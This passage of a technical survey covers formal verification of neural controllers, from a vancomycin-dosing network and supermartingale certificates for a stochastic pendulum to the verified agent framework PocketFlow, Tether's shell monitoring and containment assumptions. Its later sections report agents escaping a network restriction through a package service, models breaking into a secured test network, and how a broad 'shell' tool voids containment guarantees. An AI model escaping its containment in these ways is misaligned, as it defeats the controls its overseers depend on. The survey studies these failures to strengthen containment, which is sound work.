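The proof assumes that every camera reading is accurate enough, so a statistical guarantee doesn't fit it. A camera system that is accurate enough in 9,999 of 10,000 readings, and takes ten readings per second, breaks this assumption about every 17 minutes on average. One bad reading can be enough to cause an accident, because the newest error counts twice. If a car on the centre line in steady wind applies the ideal correction to a reading that is 2 metres out, it is 4 metres from the centre one step later. *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) lists probabilistic guarantees among the open problems. Another is that the laws of physics often lead to non-linear requirements, which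 Marabou cannot check.

### From steering to drug doses

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) proves the car theorem in three more proof assistants and applies the method to a device that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic. The device's network receives five numbers (the drug concentration in the patient's blood, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight) and outputs a dose.

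Here the environment changes continuously. After each dose, the concentration rises as the body absorbs the drug and then falls exponentially. The invariant is that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit. The proof again requires the network to satisfy one inequality: the current concentration plus the most the new dose will ever add must not exceed the limit. This is sufficient if all earlier doses have passed their peak, because their contribution can then only fall. The device therefore has to wait between doses at least as long as a dose takes to peak.

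In the example settings, the concentration limit is 30, and each unit of the drug adds at most about 0.0415 to the concentration. The network may therefore give at most about 241 units at a concentration of 20 and about 24 units at 29.

The environment assumption is the equation for how the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, which treats the body as a single volume of blood. The proof works for any two unequal positive rates of absorption and elimination, but the check of the network uses specific values. If a patient eliminates the drug at a rate of 1 instead of the assumed 3.5, the dose of 241 units can raise the concentration by almost 16 instead of 10. At a concentration of 20, the inequality is then false, so the proof no longer guarantees that the patient stays below the limit. The patient may still stay below it, because the drug from earlier doses keeps wearing off while the body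 absorbs the new dose.

The controller has more inputs than the car's, but its network is no larger, with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. Most of the added difficulty is in the proof about the patient, which takes about 1,200 lines in the proof assistant Rocq. Daggitt and colleagues trained this network on the inequality to show that some network can satisfy it. Satisfying the inequality does not show that the doses would cure anyone, since a network that gives almost no vancomycin also satisfies it.

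Automatic tools can analyse a network and its environment without a hand-written proof, by calculating which states the combined system can reach. According to Daggitt and colleagues, these tools rarely cover more than a few hundred steps, whereas the proofs about the car and the patient have no time limit. But someone has to find a suitable invariant for those proofs. Other researchers train a second neural network to supply the certificate.

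## An inverted pendulum under random disturbance: learned certificates for learned controllers

An inverted pendulum is a rod that balances on its lower end, where a motor can turn it either way. Control engineers use it as a standard test because the rod falls over unless the motor keeps correcting it. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, describe its state with two numbers, the angle θ from upright and the angular velocity φ. The angular velocity changes at the rate

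(g/L) sin θ + (Mu − bφ)/(mL²) + random noise.

The first term is gravity, which pulls a leaning rod further over. In the second term, u is the output of a neural network, M scales it to a turning force, b is friction, and m and L are the rod's mass and length. A typical task is to bring the rod close to upright without letting it spin too fast, which is a reach-avoid property.

The proof about the car covered every wind within a limit. For the pendulum, researchers instead assume that the noise follows a known probability distribution and prove that the controller succeeds with at least a certain probability.

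### Why a fall at every step is too much to ask

A simpler system shows the difficulty. A counter starts at 2. At each step, it goes down by 1 with probability 0.7 or up by 1 with probability 0.3. The target is 0 and the unsafe state is 10.

No progress measure V can fall at every possible step, because the counter can go from 2 to 3 and back to 2, which would require V(2) > V(3) > V(2). No invariant can exclude the unsafe state either, because eight upward steps in a row lead from 2 to 10. This happens only about 7 times in 100,000, but a proof that covers every possible run must include it. Neustroev and colleagues point out that such a proof must even cover runs with probability zero, such as one in which the noise pushes the same way forever.

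The way out is to require only that V fall on average. A quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value is a *supermartingale*. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, built a certificate on this idea. Their *reach-avoid supermartingale* for a probability p below 1 is a continuous function V that satisfies four conditions:

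1. V is never negative.
2. V is at most 1 in every initial state.
3. V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
4. There is a fixed ε > 0 such that, from every state outside the target where V is at most 1/(1 − p), the expected next value of V is lower than the present one by at least ε.

If such a function exists, then from every initial state the system has a probability of at least p of reaching the target without first entering an unsafe state. For p = 99%, for example, V must be at least 100 in the unsafe states.

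We can see why by following a run until it reaches the target or V reaches the threshold 1/(1 − p), whichever comes first.

**Almost every run stops.** V starts at 1 or less and falls by at least ε per step on average. Since it can't go below 0, the expected number of steps is at most 1/ε. This number would be infinite if runs that never stop had positive probability, so they have probability 0.

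**The probability that a run stops at the threshold is at most 1 − p.** Call this probability q. V is at least 1/(1 − p) at the end of the runs that stop there and at least 0 at the end of the others, so its expected final value is at least q/(1 − p). V starts at no more than 1 and falls on average, so its expected final value is also at most 1. Therefore q is at most 1 − p.

All other runs reach the target, and they avoid the unsafe states because V stays below the threshold. V therefore serves as both a progress measure and an invariant, although the system stays in the region below the threshold only with high probability. If p is 1, the threshold is infinite, so the method cannot certify that a system with unsafe states never enters them.

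### Three certificates for the counter

For the counter, let V(x) = 2^(x−2). Its expected next value is

0.7 × 2^(x−3) + 0.3 × 2^(x−1) = (0.35 + 0.6) × 2^(x−2) = 0.95 V(x).

V therefore falls by 5% per step on average. The smallest fall is at x = 1, where V is 0.5 and loses 0.025, so ε can be 0.025. V is 1 at the start and 2⁸ = 256 in the unsafe state, so it certifies success with probability at least 1 − 1/256, or about 99.6%. Other functions certify more or less:

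| V(x) | Average fall per step | V in the unsafe state | Certified probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 0.2 | 5 | 80% |
| 2^(x−2) | 5% of V | 256 | 99.6% |
| 2.3^(x−2) | 0.6% of V | 783 | 99.87% |

A standard formula for random walks gives the counter's exact failure probability as ((7/3)² − 1)/((7/3)¹⁰ − 1), so the counter succeeds about 99.91% of the time. All three certificates are valid, but the steeper ones come closer to the exact value. The steepness is limited because V no longer falls on average once the base reaches 7/3.

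A certificate can also be scaled so that it equals 1 in the unsafe state. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (Abate, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) uses functions of this kind, which need only be at least 1 in the states of interest and not rise on average elsewhere. The value in any other state is then an upper limit on the probability of ever reaching the states of interest from there. For the counter, 2^(x−10) gives a limit of 1/256 from 2 and 1/32 from 5. Because V doesn't have to fall, such a function can show that the system probably avoids danger, but not that it reaches a target.

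### The learner and the verifier

We found V for the counter by trying powers, but this is hopeless for a pendulum under the control of a neural network. Žikelić and colleagues therefore train a second network to be V. Their method alternates between a *learner*, which proposes a certificate, and a *verifier*, which checks it:

1. Reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error with rewards, produces a first version of the controller.
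2. The learner trains the second network on sampled states, with a penalty wherever it violates one of the four conditions. The network's last unit cannot output a negative number, so the first condition always holds.
3. The verifier checks the other three conditions over the whole state space.
4. If a check fails, the verifier returns the states where it failed. The learner adds these counterexamples to its training data and adjusts both networks, and the verifier tries again with a finer grid.

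The loop ends when V passes or time runs out.

For the conditions on initial and unsafe states, the verifier divides the space into cells and calculates a range for V on each by passing intervals through the network. The condition on the average fall is harder to check. The verifier tests it only at the points of a grid, then extends the result to the states in between using a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Suppose the expected change in V differs by at most 5 per unit of distance between states, and every state is within 0.01 of a grid point. If V falls by more than 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 on average at every grid point, it falls on average everywhere. The Lipschitz constant for the expected change combines those of V, the controller and the pendulum's equations.

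The verifier also has to average V over the noise. It divides the possible disturbances into cells, finds the highest value of V that each cell can lead to, and averages these values, weighted by the cells' probabilities. The result is at least as high as the true average, so any error makes the check stricter.

Abate, Edwards and colleagues check the conditions without a grid. They use a solver for logical formulas with arithmetic, which covers all states at once.

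### What the first version could certify

Žikelić and colleagues tested their method on three tasks with random noise. The highest probabilities the loop proved were 93.3% for a simple linear system, 92.1% for the pendulum, and 90.4% for an agent steering around two obstacles. For comparison, they trained a function only to decrease towards the target, then calculated what it implied about safety. This gave 47.9% for the pendulum and no guarantee for the obstacle task, so training for safety and reaching the target together worked better.

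A second experiment started from controllers with a fifth of the usual training. When the loop kept these controllers fixed and trained only V, it found no certificate for any task. When it could also adjust the controller, it reached 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for the obstacles, but still failed for the pendulum.

This failure can occur even when the controller succeeds often enough, because the learner may miss a valid V or the verifier's bounds may be too loose to confirm one. The algorithm therefore returns "unknown" when it runs out of time.

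A guarantee of 92.1% is also weak for most purposes, since it allows up to 79 failures in 1,000 starts on average.

### Why high probabilities need steep functions

V has to climb from at most 1 in the initial states to at least 1/(1 − p) in the unsafe ones. If the two sets are a distance d apart, its Lipschitz constant is at least

(1/(1 − p) − 1)/d.

For d = 1, this is 9 if p is 90% but 999,999 if p is 99.9999%. A steeper function needs a finer grid, and in two dimensions a grid ten times finer has a hundred times as many points.

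*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) solves this by training a network to represent the logarithm of V. The logarithm has to be at most 0 in the initial states and at least ln(1/(1 − p)) in the unsafe ones. For p = 99.9999%, the second bound is only about 13.8. For the counter, V = 2^(x−2) has a slope of about 177 at x = 10, while its logarithm has a slope of 0.69 everywhere.

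The condition on the average fall still has to be about V itself, because the proof uses the average of V. It becomes

ln E[exp(new value)] ≤ old value − ε,

where E is the average over the noise. The counter's fall of 5% turns into a fall of 0.051 in every state. This helps the verifier, which can now allow for the gaps between grid points as a percentage of V. In the old version, the allowance was the same everywhere and had to suit the steepest part of V. In an example with p = 99.99%, Badings and colleagues calculate that the new check works with a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension. In two dimensions, that is over 3,600 times fewer points.

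They also calculate tighter Lipschitz constants. The usual method multiplies the worst-case constants of each layer, as if all the worst cases happened together. Their method accounts for some units having less effect on the next layer, and for part of each unit's response being linear, which means consecutive layers can partly cancel out. For a small example network, this lowers the bound from 10 to 4. Their verifier also refines the grid only around points where a finer grid could turn a failed check into a pass.

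Each task ran ten times on one computer with a single graphics card, using networks with three hidden layers of 128 units. Each run of the first six tasks in the table had a limit of 30 minutes.

| Task | Dimensions | Highest probability certified | Average time | Unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 99.9999% | 42 seconds | None |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | 99.9999% | 175 seconds | 1 of 10 |
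| Pendulum | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 seconds | None |
| Obstacle avoidance | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 seconds | None |
| Triple integrator (a larger linear system) | 3 | 99.9999% | 454 seconds | None |
| Planar robot | 3 | 99.99% | 400 seconds | 1 of 10 |
| A preliminary test | 4 | 99.99% | Up to 90 minutes | 5 of 10 |

The highest probability tested was 99.9999%. On the same computer, the paper's own version of the older method took 721 seconds to certify 80% for the pendulum and failed at 90%. The new method is less reliable when the starting controller comes from other training algorithms. It often ran out of time on the pendulum with one choice of settings but succeeded every time with another.

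### Reaching upright and staying there

A reach-avoid guarantee ends on arrival. A rod that comes upright and then falls over has met the requirement, although it has not converged.

Neustroev and colleagues add conditions for staying in the target. Inside the target, V must decrease on average whenever its value is between a low level α and a higher level β. By the same argument as before, the system then stays in the target with probability at least 1 − α/β. They also use continuous time, because a discrete-time model only approximates a physical pendulum. Their learner needed about three rounds of verification for the pendulum, at 15 seconds each. They tested only one other system, which also had two dimensions.

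The guarantee of staying forever does not apply to this pendulum, because the theorem assumes that the noise vanishes at the balance point, but the pendulum's noise has constant strength. Such noise will eventually push the rod out of any bounded region. Even if the chance of leaving within an hour is only one in a million, the probability of staying for n hours shrinks towards zero as n grows. A guarantee for a fixed period, such as one hour, would be possible.

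In both methods, training only penalises violations, and the verifier checks afterwards whether any remain. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) instead enforces the conditions during training. Its tasks are harder and include a pendulum that must swing up from near the bottom with limited force, and a chaotic three-dimensional system.

### When a value function is already a certificate

Many reinforcement-learning methods already compute a *value function*, which gives a controller's expected total reward from each state onwards. A *discount factor* γ below 1 makes later rewards count less. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) show in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* when this function also provides a certificate without extra work.

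A robot may be required to keep returning to its charger forever. It receives a reward of 1 for each step at the charger and 0 for every other step. With discount factor γ, no controller can collect more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and the certificate is this maximum minus the value function.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot moves one step closer to the charger each time until it arrives, then stays there. The maximum value is 10, and the value from d steps away is 10 × 0.9^d. Subtracting the value from the maximum gives a certificate of 2.71 at three steps, 1.9 at two, 1 at one and 0 at the charger. The certificate falls because each step brings the same rewards closer, which removes one factor of 0.9 from the value.

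The theorem assumes that the robot starts in a set of states it never leaves, that it reaches the charger from each of these states with probability 1, and that the same upper limit on the expected time to get there applies to all of them. Without this limit, the decreases in the certificate could become arbitrarily small as the distance grows, so no fixed ε would work for all distances. From 100 steps away, for example, the certificate falls by only about 0.00003.

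For more complicated requirements, Abate and colleagues offer two ways to choose the rewards. The first requires knowing the states from which the controller will never again meet the events in question, which is usually unrealistic. The second needs only the requirement, but it discounts rewards only in some states, and nobody knows yet how well this works in ordinary training.

They tested both on a slippery 20 × 20 grid, where a move goes in the intended direction two times out of three and sideways otherwise. For each of eight requirements, they took one controller that meets it with probability 1 and one that doesn't. The certificates passed the check for all eight good controllers and failed for all eight bad ones. Another program confirmed the probabilities. One bad controller, for example, reached its goal without falling into a hole only 45% of the time.

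The grid is small enough that we can calculate the value function exactly, but a neural network only approximates it, and the effect of the errors is an open question. If an approximate function passes the check, though, the proof is valid even if nobody can confirm the theorem's assumptions. The larger restriction is that these certificates apply only to requirements that a controller meets with probability 1, so a pendulum controller that succeeds 99.9999% of the time would not get one.

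### Certificates for any temporal requirement

The charger requirement is an *ω-regular property*. This class includes everything a finite automaton can express about infinite runs, such as "after every fault, the robot eventually returns to its base". If we add the automaton's state to the state of the closed loop, each of these properties becomes a list of conditions of the form "A happens only finitely often, or B happens infinitely often".

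*Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) gave the first supermartingale certificate for the whole class of omega-regular properties. V must fall by ε on average in states where A happens without B, may rise or fall where B happens, and must not rise on average elsewhere. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to probabilities below 1 by combining a certificate for safety with one for liveness. Both methods need a supporting invariant, as ordinary progress measures do.

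A valid certificate of this kind proves that a system meets its requirement, but some systems meet a requirement and have no such certificate. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe, Ichtchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a casino that lends money. A gambler starts with 1 dollar and wins or loses 1 dollar on each coin toss. The coin is fair except while the gambler is in debt, when the casino uses one that favours the house. The casino wants to know whether the gambler will eventually stay in debt forever.

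With probability 1, the gambler eventually ends up in debt permanently. A gambler with money always falls into debt sooner or later. If the unfair coin lets the gambler win 45% of the time, a gambler who owes 1 dollar gets out of debt with probability 0.45/0.55, or about 82%. Each fall into debt therefore has at least an 18% chance of being permanent, so the probability of getting out infinitely many times is 0.

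But the expected time until the first debt is infinite. A function that starts at V and falls by ε per step would limit this time to V/ε, so no such function exists. Kura and Unno (2025), in *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification*, avoid this limitation by using certificates whose values are probability distributions. These exist whenever a property holds with probability 1, but they are hard for a program to construct.

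Abate, Giacobbe, Ichtchenko and colleagues use only ordinary numbers and divide the problem into parts. For each condition on A and B, their method requires a region J from which the probability of ever returning to A is at most some fixed number less than 1. It also requires an invariant region I. From every state in I, the system must reach B or J, or leave I, with probability 1. The property then holds with at least the probability that the system stays in I forever. In the casino example, A contains the states with money, B is empty, J contains the states in debt, and I contains all states.

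They prove that suitable regions always exist. The regions can show that a property holds with probability 1 when it does, and otherwise can establish a probability as close to the true one as desired. It follows that certificates made of ordinary functions exist for systems whose states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, like the gambler's wealth. The regions also exist for the pendulum, but its angles can't be numbered this way, so the result doesn't supply a complete set of certificates for it. The result also doesn't include a method for finding the regions.

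### Language models as guessers

Language models can also do the guessing. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, built RAINFALL, a tool that proves that loops in C programs end. One of their examples repeats two assignments for as long as x is above 0: subtract y from x, then add 1 to y. If y starts out negative, x grows at first. They show that no formula of the form ax + by + c falls at every step, but a pair in dictionary order does. Its first part is 1 − y while y is at most 0, and 0 afterwards. Its second part is x. From x = 3 and y = −2, the pair runs

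(3, 3), (2, 5), (1, 6), (0, 6), (0, 5), (0, 3),

and then x is 0 and the loop ends.

RAINFALL marks where in the program the model must fill in a ranking function and the claims that this function decreases and stays above its lower limit. It then checks that the model has left the original program unchanged, that no claim is missing, and that the claims are true. Without the first check, a model could "prove" termination by altering the loop. If a check fails, the model gets an explanation and tries again.

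With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, RAINFALL proved termination for 333 of 358 programs, all of which do terminate. This is 22 more than PROTON 2.1, the winner of the termination category in a 2026 verification competition. Together, the two tools proved termination for 346. The programs contain only single loops, and the proofs ignore integer overflow, where a number becomes too large for its variable. The programs also contain no random noise, so the task is closer to the storeroom than to the pendulum.

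### Known equations, known noise, few dimensions

A certified probability of 99.9999% means that a million runs of the modelled pendulum should produce at most one failure on average. A real pendulum may fail more often if the model is inaccurate, and even a small error in the model can invalidate the proof. If the counter goes up with probability 0.35 instead of 0.3, the expected next value of 2^(x−2) is 1.025 times the present one, so V rises on average and the certificate is invalid. The guarantee is also false, because the counter then succeeds only 99.5% of the time, less than the certified 99.6%. If the counter is equally likely to go up or down, it succeeds 80% of the time.

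The noise must also be independent from one step to the next. A real gust of wind lasts for several steps, so one push makes another in the same direction likely, and long runs of such pushes are far more common than the model predicts. Including the gust in the state fixes this, as in the proof about the car, but each such addition gives the state another dimension.

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 points along each dimension, the two-dimensional pendulum needs 10,000 points and a four-dimensional system needs 100 million. A robot arm with six joints has 12 dimensions, an angle and a velocity for each joint, and would need 10²⁴. Refining the grid only where necessary reduces these numbers but doesn't stop the growth, and the results for three and four dimensions already show the difficulty.

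The controller also receives the exact state, and the verifier needs the system's equations or at least a reliable upper bound on their steepness. Badings and colleagues leave the question of how well their method handles changes in the dynamics to future work. A designer who is only 99% sure of the noise distribution gains little from raising the certified probability from 99.99% to 99.9999%. When the transition probabilities are unknown, a guarantee has to account for the error in estimating them from data.

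## PocketFlow: an agent framework verified against any action the model may choose

The pendulum's certificate relies on equations for how the rod moves and on a known distribution of noise. Nobody has such equations for a language model, whose next action can depend on all the text it has processed. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves that the software around the model produces only permitted effects, whichever action the model picks. The proof assumes nothing about how the model chooses, not even a probability distribution over its actions.

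That software is an *agent framework*. A language model only produces text. The framework looks in that text for a tool call (a structured request to act on outside software), carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then produces more text. The model can change files or bookings only through requests that the framework carries out.

According to its documentation, PocketFlow has 100 lines of code, compared with about 405,000 for LangChain, a widely used framework. An agent in PocketFlow is a graph. Each node does one job, such as reading a file, and then names an action. The framework follows the edge labeled with that action to the next node. Moon and Varshney verified this dispatch loop in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the programmer annotates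 the code with preconditions, postconditions (what must be true when a piece of code finishes) and invariants, which Dafny then tries to prove automatically. Dafny can also translate the verified program into Python.

### A model that may return anything

The Dafny program represents the language model as a method with return type Action and no body. Without a body to examine, the verifier has to allow for every value of that type, a technique known as *havoc*. The proof therefore holds whether the model's actions are sensible, mistaken or malicious. Like the wind in the proof about the car, the model can do anything within a limit, which here is the type Action.

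The verified version has four kinds of action. If none of them is a bank transfer, a model that writes "send 5,000 dollars" gives the framework nothing to carry out. Three rules restrict the actions that do exist:

- **Reads:** the framework reads a file only if its path is inside a chosen workspace folder.
- **Tools:** it calls a tool only if the tool is on an allowed list.
- **Steps:** it takes another step only while the loop is within its limit.

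The framework records its reads, tool calls and steps, so each rule can be stated as an invariant. Every recorded path is inside the workspace, every recorded tool is on the list, and the step count never exceeds the limit.

The proof covers the possible actions one by one. Suppose the workspace is /work and the limit is 20 steps. If the model requests /work/notes.txt, the framework reads the file and adds its path to the record. The earlier paths were all inside the workspace, and so is the new one. If the model requests /private/keys.txt, the framework does nothing, so the record doesn't change. Tool calls work the same way. The framework must refuse a step when the count is already 20.

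A framework that read every file but recorded only the permitted ones would also satisfy these invariants, just as the email agent's log left out the leaked password. Moon and Varshney therefore require the *boundary events*, the effects the framework produces at each step, to follow the policy, and they derive the invariants from this requirement. A refused request must produce an event with no effect.

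The rule about reads also depends on what "inside" means. In the Dafny proof, a path is inside the workspace if it starts with the workspace's path. If this is a plain text comparison, /work/../private/keys.txt passes, but the operating system treats ".." as the folder above and opens /private/keys.txt. The framework has to resolve each path before testing it to prevent this, though the invariant holds even if it doesn't.

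### The refinement proof

The real dispatch loop has details that the policy doesn't mention, such as a history of past steps. Moon and Varshney therefore describe the framework twice. An *abstract* machine contains little more than the policy, and a *concrete* machine follows the dispatch loop. A *refinement* proof shows that the concrete machine does only what the abstract one permits. It establishes three facts:

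1. The initial states of the two machines correspond.
2. If the machines are in corresponding states and the concrete one takes a step in response to an action, the abstract one can respond to the same action with a corresponding event, and their new states correspond too.
3. If the abstract step obeys the policy, so does the corresponding concrete step.

Dafny also has to prove that the abstract machine obeys the policy for every sequence of actions. For any run of the concrete machine, the abstract machine can start in a corresponding state (by the first fact) and follow the run step by step with the same actions (by the second). This abstract run obeys the policy, so the concrete run does too (by the third), regardless of how the model chose the actions.

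The second fact can need its own invariant. Suppose the concrete machine compares the length of its history with the limit, while the abstract machine uses a step counter. The two agree only if the history has one entry per step. The Dafny proof includes a condition that ties the length of the history to the step count.

Dafny then translates the verified loop into Python. Moon and Varshney ran the result on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. The guarantee applies to this translated program, not to PocketFlow's original 100 lines. It relies on the Dafny verifier and compiler, and on a small piece of unverified code that turns the model's text into an Action. The concrete machine leaves out concurrency, timing and hardware, so the proof does not cover them.

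### Specifications that constrain nothing

Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the framework's code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specification and the proof, starting from a trusted template. The pipeline that ran both models is itself a PocketFlow graph. When a proof failed, Opus could revise only the proof file, so it could not make the proof pass by relaxing the policy.

A mistake in the specification is more serious than one in the proof, because Dafny rejects a faulty proof but only checks a program against the specification it has. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder. Its specification requires only that the answer not be negative. For a ladder whose single rung is at height 463, with steps of at most 1, the program correctly returns 462, but a program that always returns 0 also passes verification.

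Silva and colleagues call a specification *strong* if it allows exactly one output for each valid input, and *weak* if it allows more than one for some input. In one part of a public benchmark, they proved that 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were weak. Moon and Varshney's policy is deliberately weak by this definition because it is meant to permit many behaviours, so it should be judged by whether it excludes the dangerous ones.

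Human experts miss such gaps too. IronFleet is a verified distributed system whose proof style Moon and Varshney adopted. Its specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. Silva and colleagues recount that other researchers disabled the code that filters out repeated requests, and that the program still passed verification. A later tool, IronSpec, found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems.

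A specification can also be missing. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (*Verified but Vacuous*, 2026) had Opus 4.7 solve 164 programming problems ten times each, using an existing Dafny-based method. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For those, Dafny checked properties such as termination but not whether the answers were right.

A statement is *vacuous* if it is true only because the situation it describes never arises. For example, "every request gets an answer" is true of a system that receives no requests. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces the concept to 2001 work by Beer and colleagues, which gave an efficient way to detect vacuous statements in model checking. The check of the nuclear-inspection robot had this weakness if its simulated sensors never reported an obstacle as too close.

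Moon and Varshney took two precautions. The first is an *information barrier*. When Opus writes the safety conditions, it receives a description of the framework's interface and the template, but not the framework's code. Otherwise it might write a specification that merely redescribes the code. (The barrier can't remove what Opus learned in training, which may include PocketFlow's public code.) The second is a set of three checks before the final verification:

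- **Resolution:** Dafny can parse and type-check the specification within 30 seconds.
- **Vacuity:** verification fails if the pipeline strips the invariant to a bare minimum and empties the proofs.
- **Discrimination:** verification fails if a language model inserts a plausible mistake into the proof file.

### Four runs and one unmonitored effect

They tested the pipeline with and without the barrier on two agents, one that reads files and one that looks up documents to answer questions. Each of the four runs used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process). Runs without the barrier used 25 to 56% more tokens than runs with it, because Opus also received the code. Dafny verified each path through an agent's graph in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Every path passed all three checks and the final verification.

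One of these specifications nevertheless left the agent's main effect unmonitored. The document agent may read only documents on an allowed list, but the template had no fields for documents. With the barrier, Opus put documents in the fields for tools, so "every tool call is on the allowed list" meant that every document the agent had read was on its list. Without the barrier, Opus recognised from the code that documents are not tools and left the record of tool calls empty. The statement was then true only because there were no tool calls, and nothing in the specification restricted which documents the agent could read.

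The vacuity and discrimination checks missed this because they tested the proof as a whole. Other parts of the proof, such as the conditions on steps and history, still constrained the machine, so verification failed after each deliberate change, as it should. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each safety condition applies to something in at least one reachable state. An empty list of tool calls would fail this check.

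The barrier therefore helped, but not by preventing specifications that redescribe the code, as they intended. None of the four specifications did so, even without the barrier. For the file-reading agent, access to the code added only a few details, such as an extra condition on the history. The evidence that the barrier prevents omissions comes from a single agent, and even for that agent a reader has to know that "tool call" means "document".

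### A more capable model, the same proof

Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable. This is true of the theorem, because it covers every sequence of actions and so a more capable model cannot choose one that the proof left out.

Applying the theorem to a running agent also requires assuming *effect exclusivity*, which means that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the verified interface. Security engineers call a similar principle *complete mediation*. A software library that opens its own network connection would violate the assumption, and so could a bug in Python or the operating system. Moon and Varshney say that the theorem does not cover such routes. They mention a flaw in the Linux kernel that had existed for nearly a decade before its disclosure, and recommend running the framework inside a sandbox,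 which limits what the whole process can do.

They also argue that whether the running program matches its specification depends on ordinary code, not on the model's capability. A flaw exists whether or not the model can find it, but a more capable model is more likely to use it. A weak model might run for years on a flawed system without leaving the verified interface, while a stronger one might find a way out on the first day. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) therefore treats the model as a potential attacker of the software that confines it. Every interface the model can reach must withstand hostile use, just as an operating system must handle any request from a malicious program.

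Recent models are good at finding such flaws. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke in without human help in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 11 such runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

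The test involved a network, not an agent framework. The models' cyber safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result shows that one model's failed attempts are poor evidence that a system will withstand the next model, but it does not show that either model could get around a verified PocketFlow.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also describes a real failure of mediation. During internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, with some safeguards disabled, agents that could not connect to the internet directly got around the restriction through a shared software package service, which could make outside requests on their behalf. The paper concludes that containment has to cover indirect routes like this one, not that containment is hopeless.

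Designers can make the assumption easier to satisfy. *Proof of Execution* (2026) proposes giving credentials, such as passwords and access keys, only to the component that carries out effects. An agent that finds another route to a bank's website would still lack the password. The paper uses this arrangement to justify assuming that the record of effects is complete. Designers can also remove actions from the interface. Every earlier prohibition still holds after the removal, as it did when "transmit" was deleted from the lander's plan.

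### When the action is a shell command

Effect exclusivity is of little use if a permitted action can do almost anything. Suppose a developer adds a tool called "shell", which runs any command the model generates, to the allowed list. If the model generates a command that deletes a folder outside the workspace, the framework confirms that "shell" is on the list and runs the command.

The record now contains one tool call and no reads. It lists no paths, so the invariant that every recorded path is inside the workspace holds trivially. The only recorded tool is on the list, and the step count is below its limit. All three invariants therefore hold even though the folder is gone. The deletion passed through the verified interface only as "the agent called shell". Moon and Varshney acknowledge that a general shell action "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive", so the agent can do whatever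 the shell can.

Inspecting the command's text before running it does not solve the problem. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) point out that a command can start a script whose effects don't appear in the command. The same command can also be harmless at one moment and harmful at the next. In their example, an agent uploads a status report, copies a confidential inventory into the report's file, and then runs the same upload command again. A monitor should permit the first upload and block the second.

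Their system, Tether, runs each command on a temporary layer over the file system and holds back its network requests. It records the requests the command makes to the operating system and translates them into a sequence of actions from a list of 11, such as "copy" and "upload". Each file has a security label, and copying a sensitive file makes the destination sensitive too. If the policy permits all the actions, Tether keeps the changes and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards them.

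Tether thus restores a short list of typed actions underneath the shell, but the translation is imprecise. If a script reads one file and then writes to another, Tether treats data as having passed between them, even if none did. It therefore blocked some harmless runs, 2.3% on one benchmark and 5% on another. It also blocked every attack within its scope, which excludes attacks through services that Tether does not trace, such as databases, and attacks that break no data-flow rule. Sistla and colleagues use the proof assistant Lean to verify properties of the policy, but the guarantee also depends on the operating system's kernel, the tracing software and the translation.

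### Safe and useless

Moon and Varshney's method applies only to properties of actions, their arguments, the resulting events and the system's state. For example, a policy can limit whom an agent writes to but cannot determine whether the message is true. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that even a rule such as "do not share sensitive data" is hard to formalise, because what counts as sensitive depends on the context.

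The proof does not show that the agent completes its task. All three invariants are safety properties, and an agent that rereads the same file until its steps run out satisfies them.

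## A file-system agent: bounding the risk of irreversible harm from logs

PocketFlow's rules either permit a tool call or forbid it. But many useful calls occasionally go wrong, and some of the damage is permanent. If we forbid every risky call, the agent may be unable to do its job. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) instead bounds the probability that an agent causes irreversible harm during a task. Baheri and Wei calculate the bound from logs of earlier runs, and it applies to any language model behind the same filter.

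### Shields

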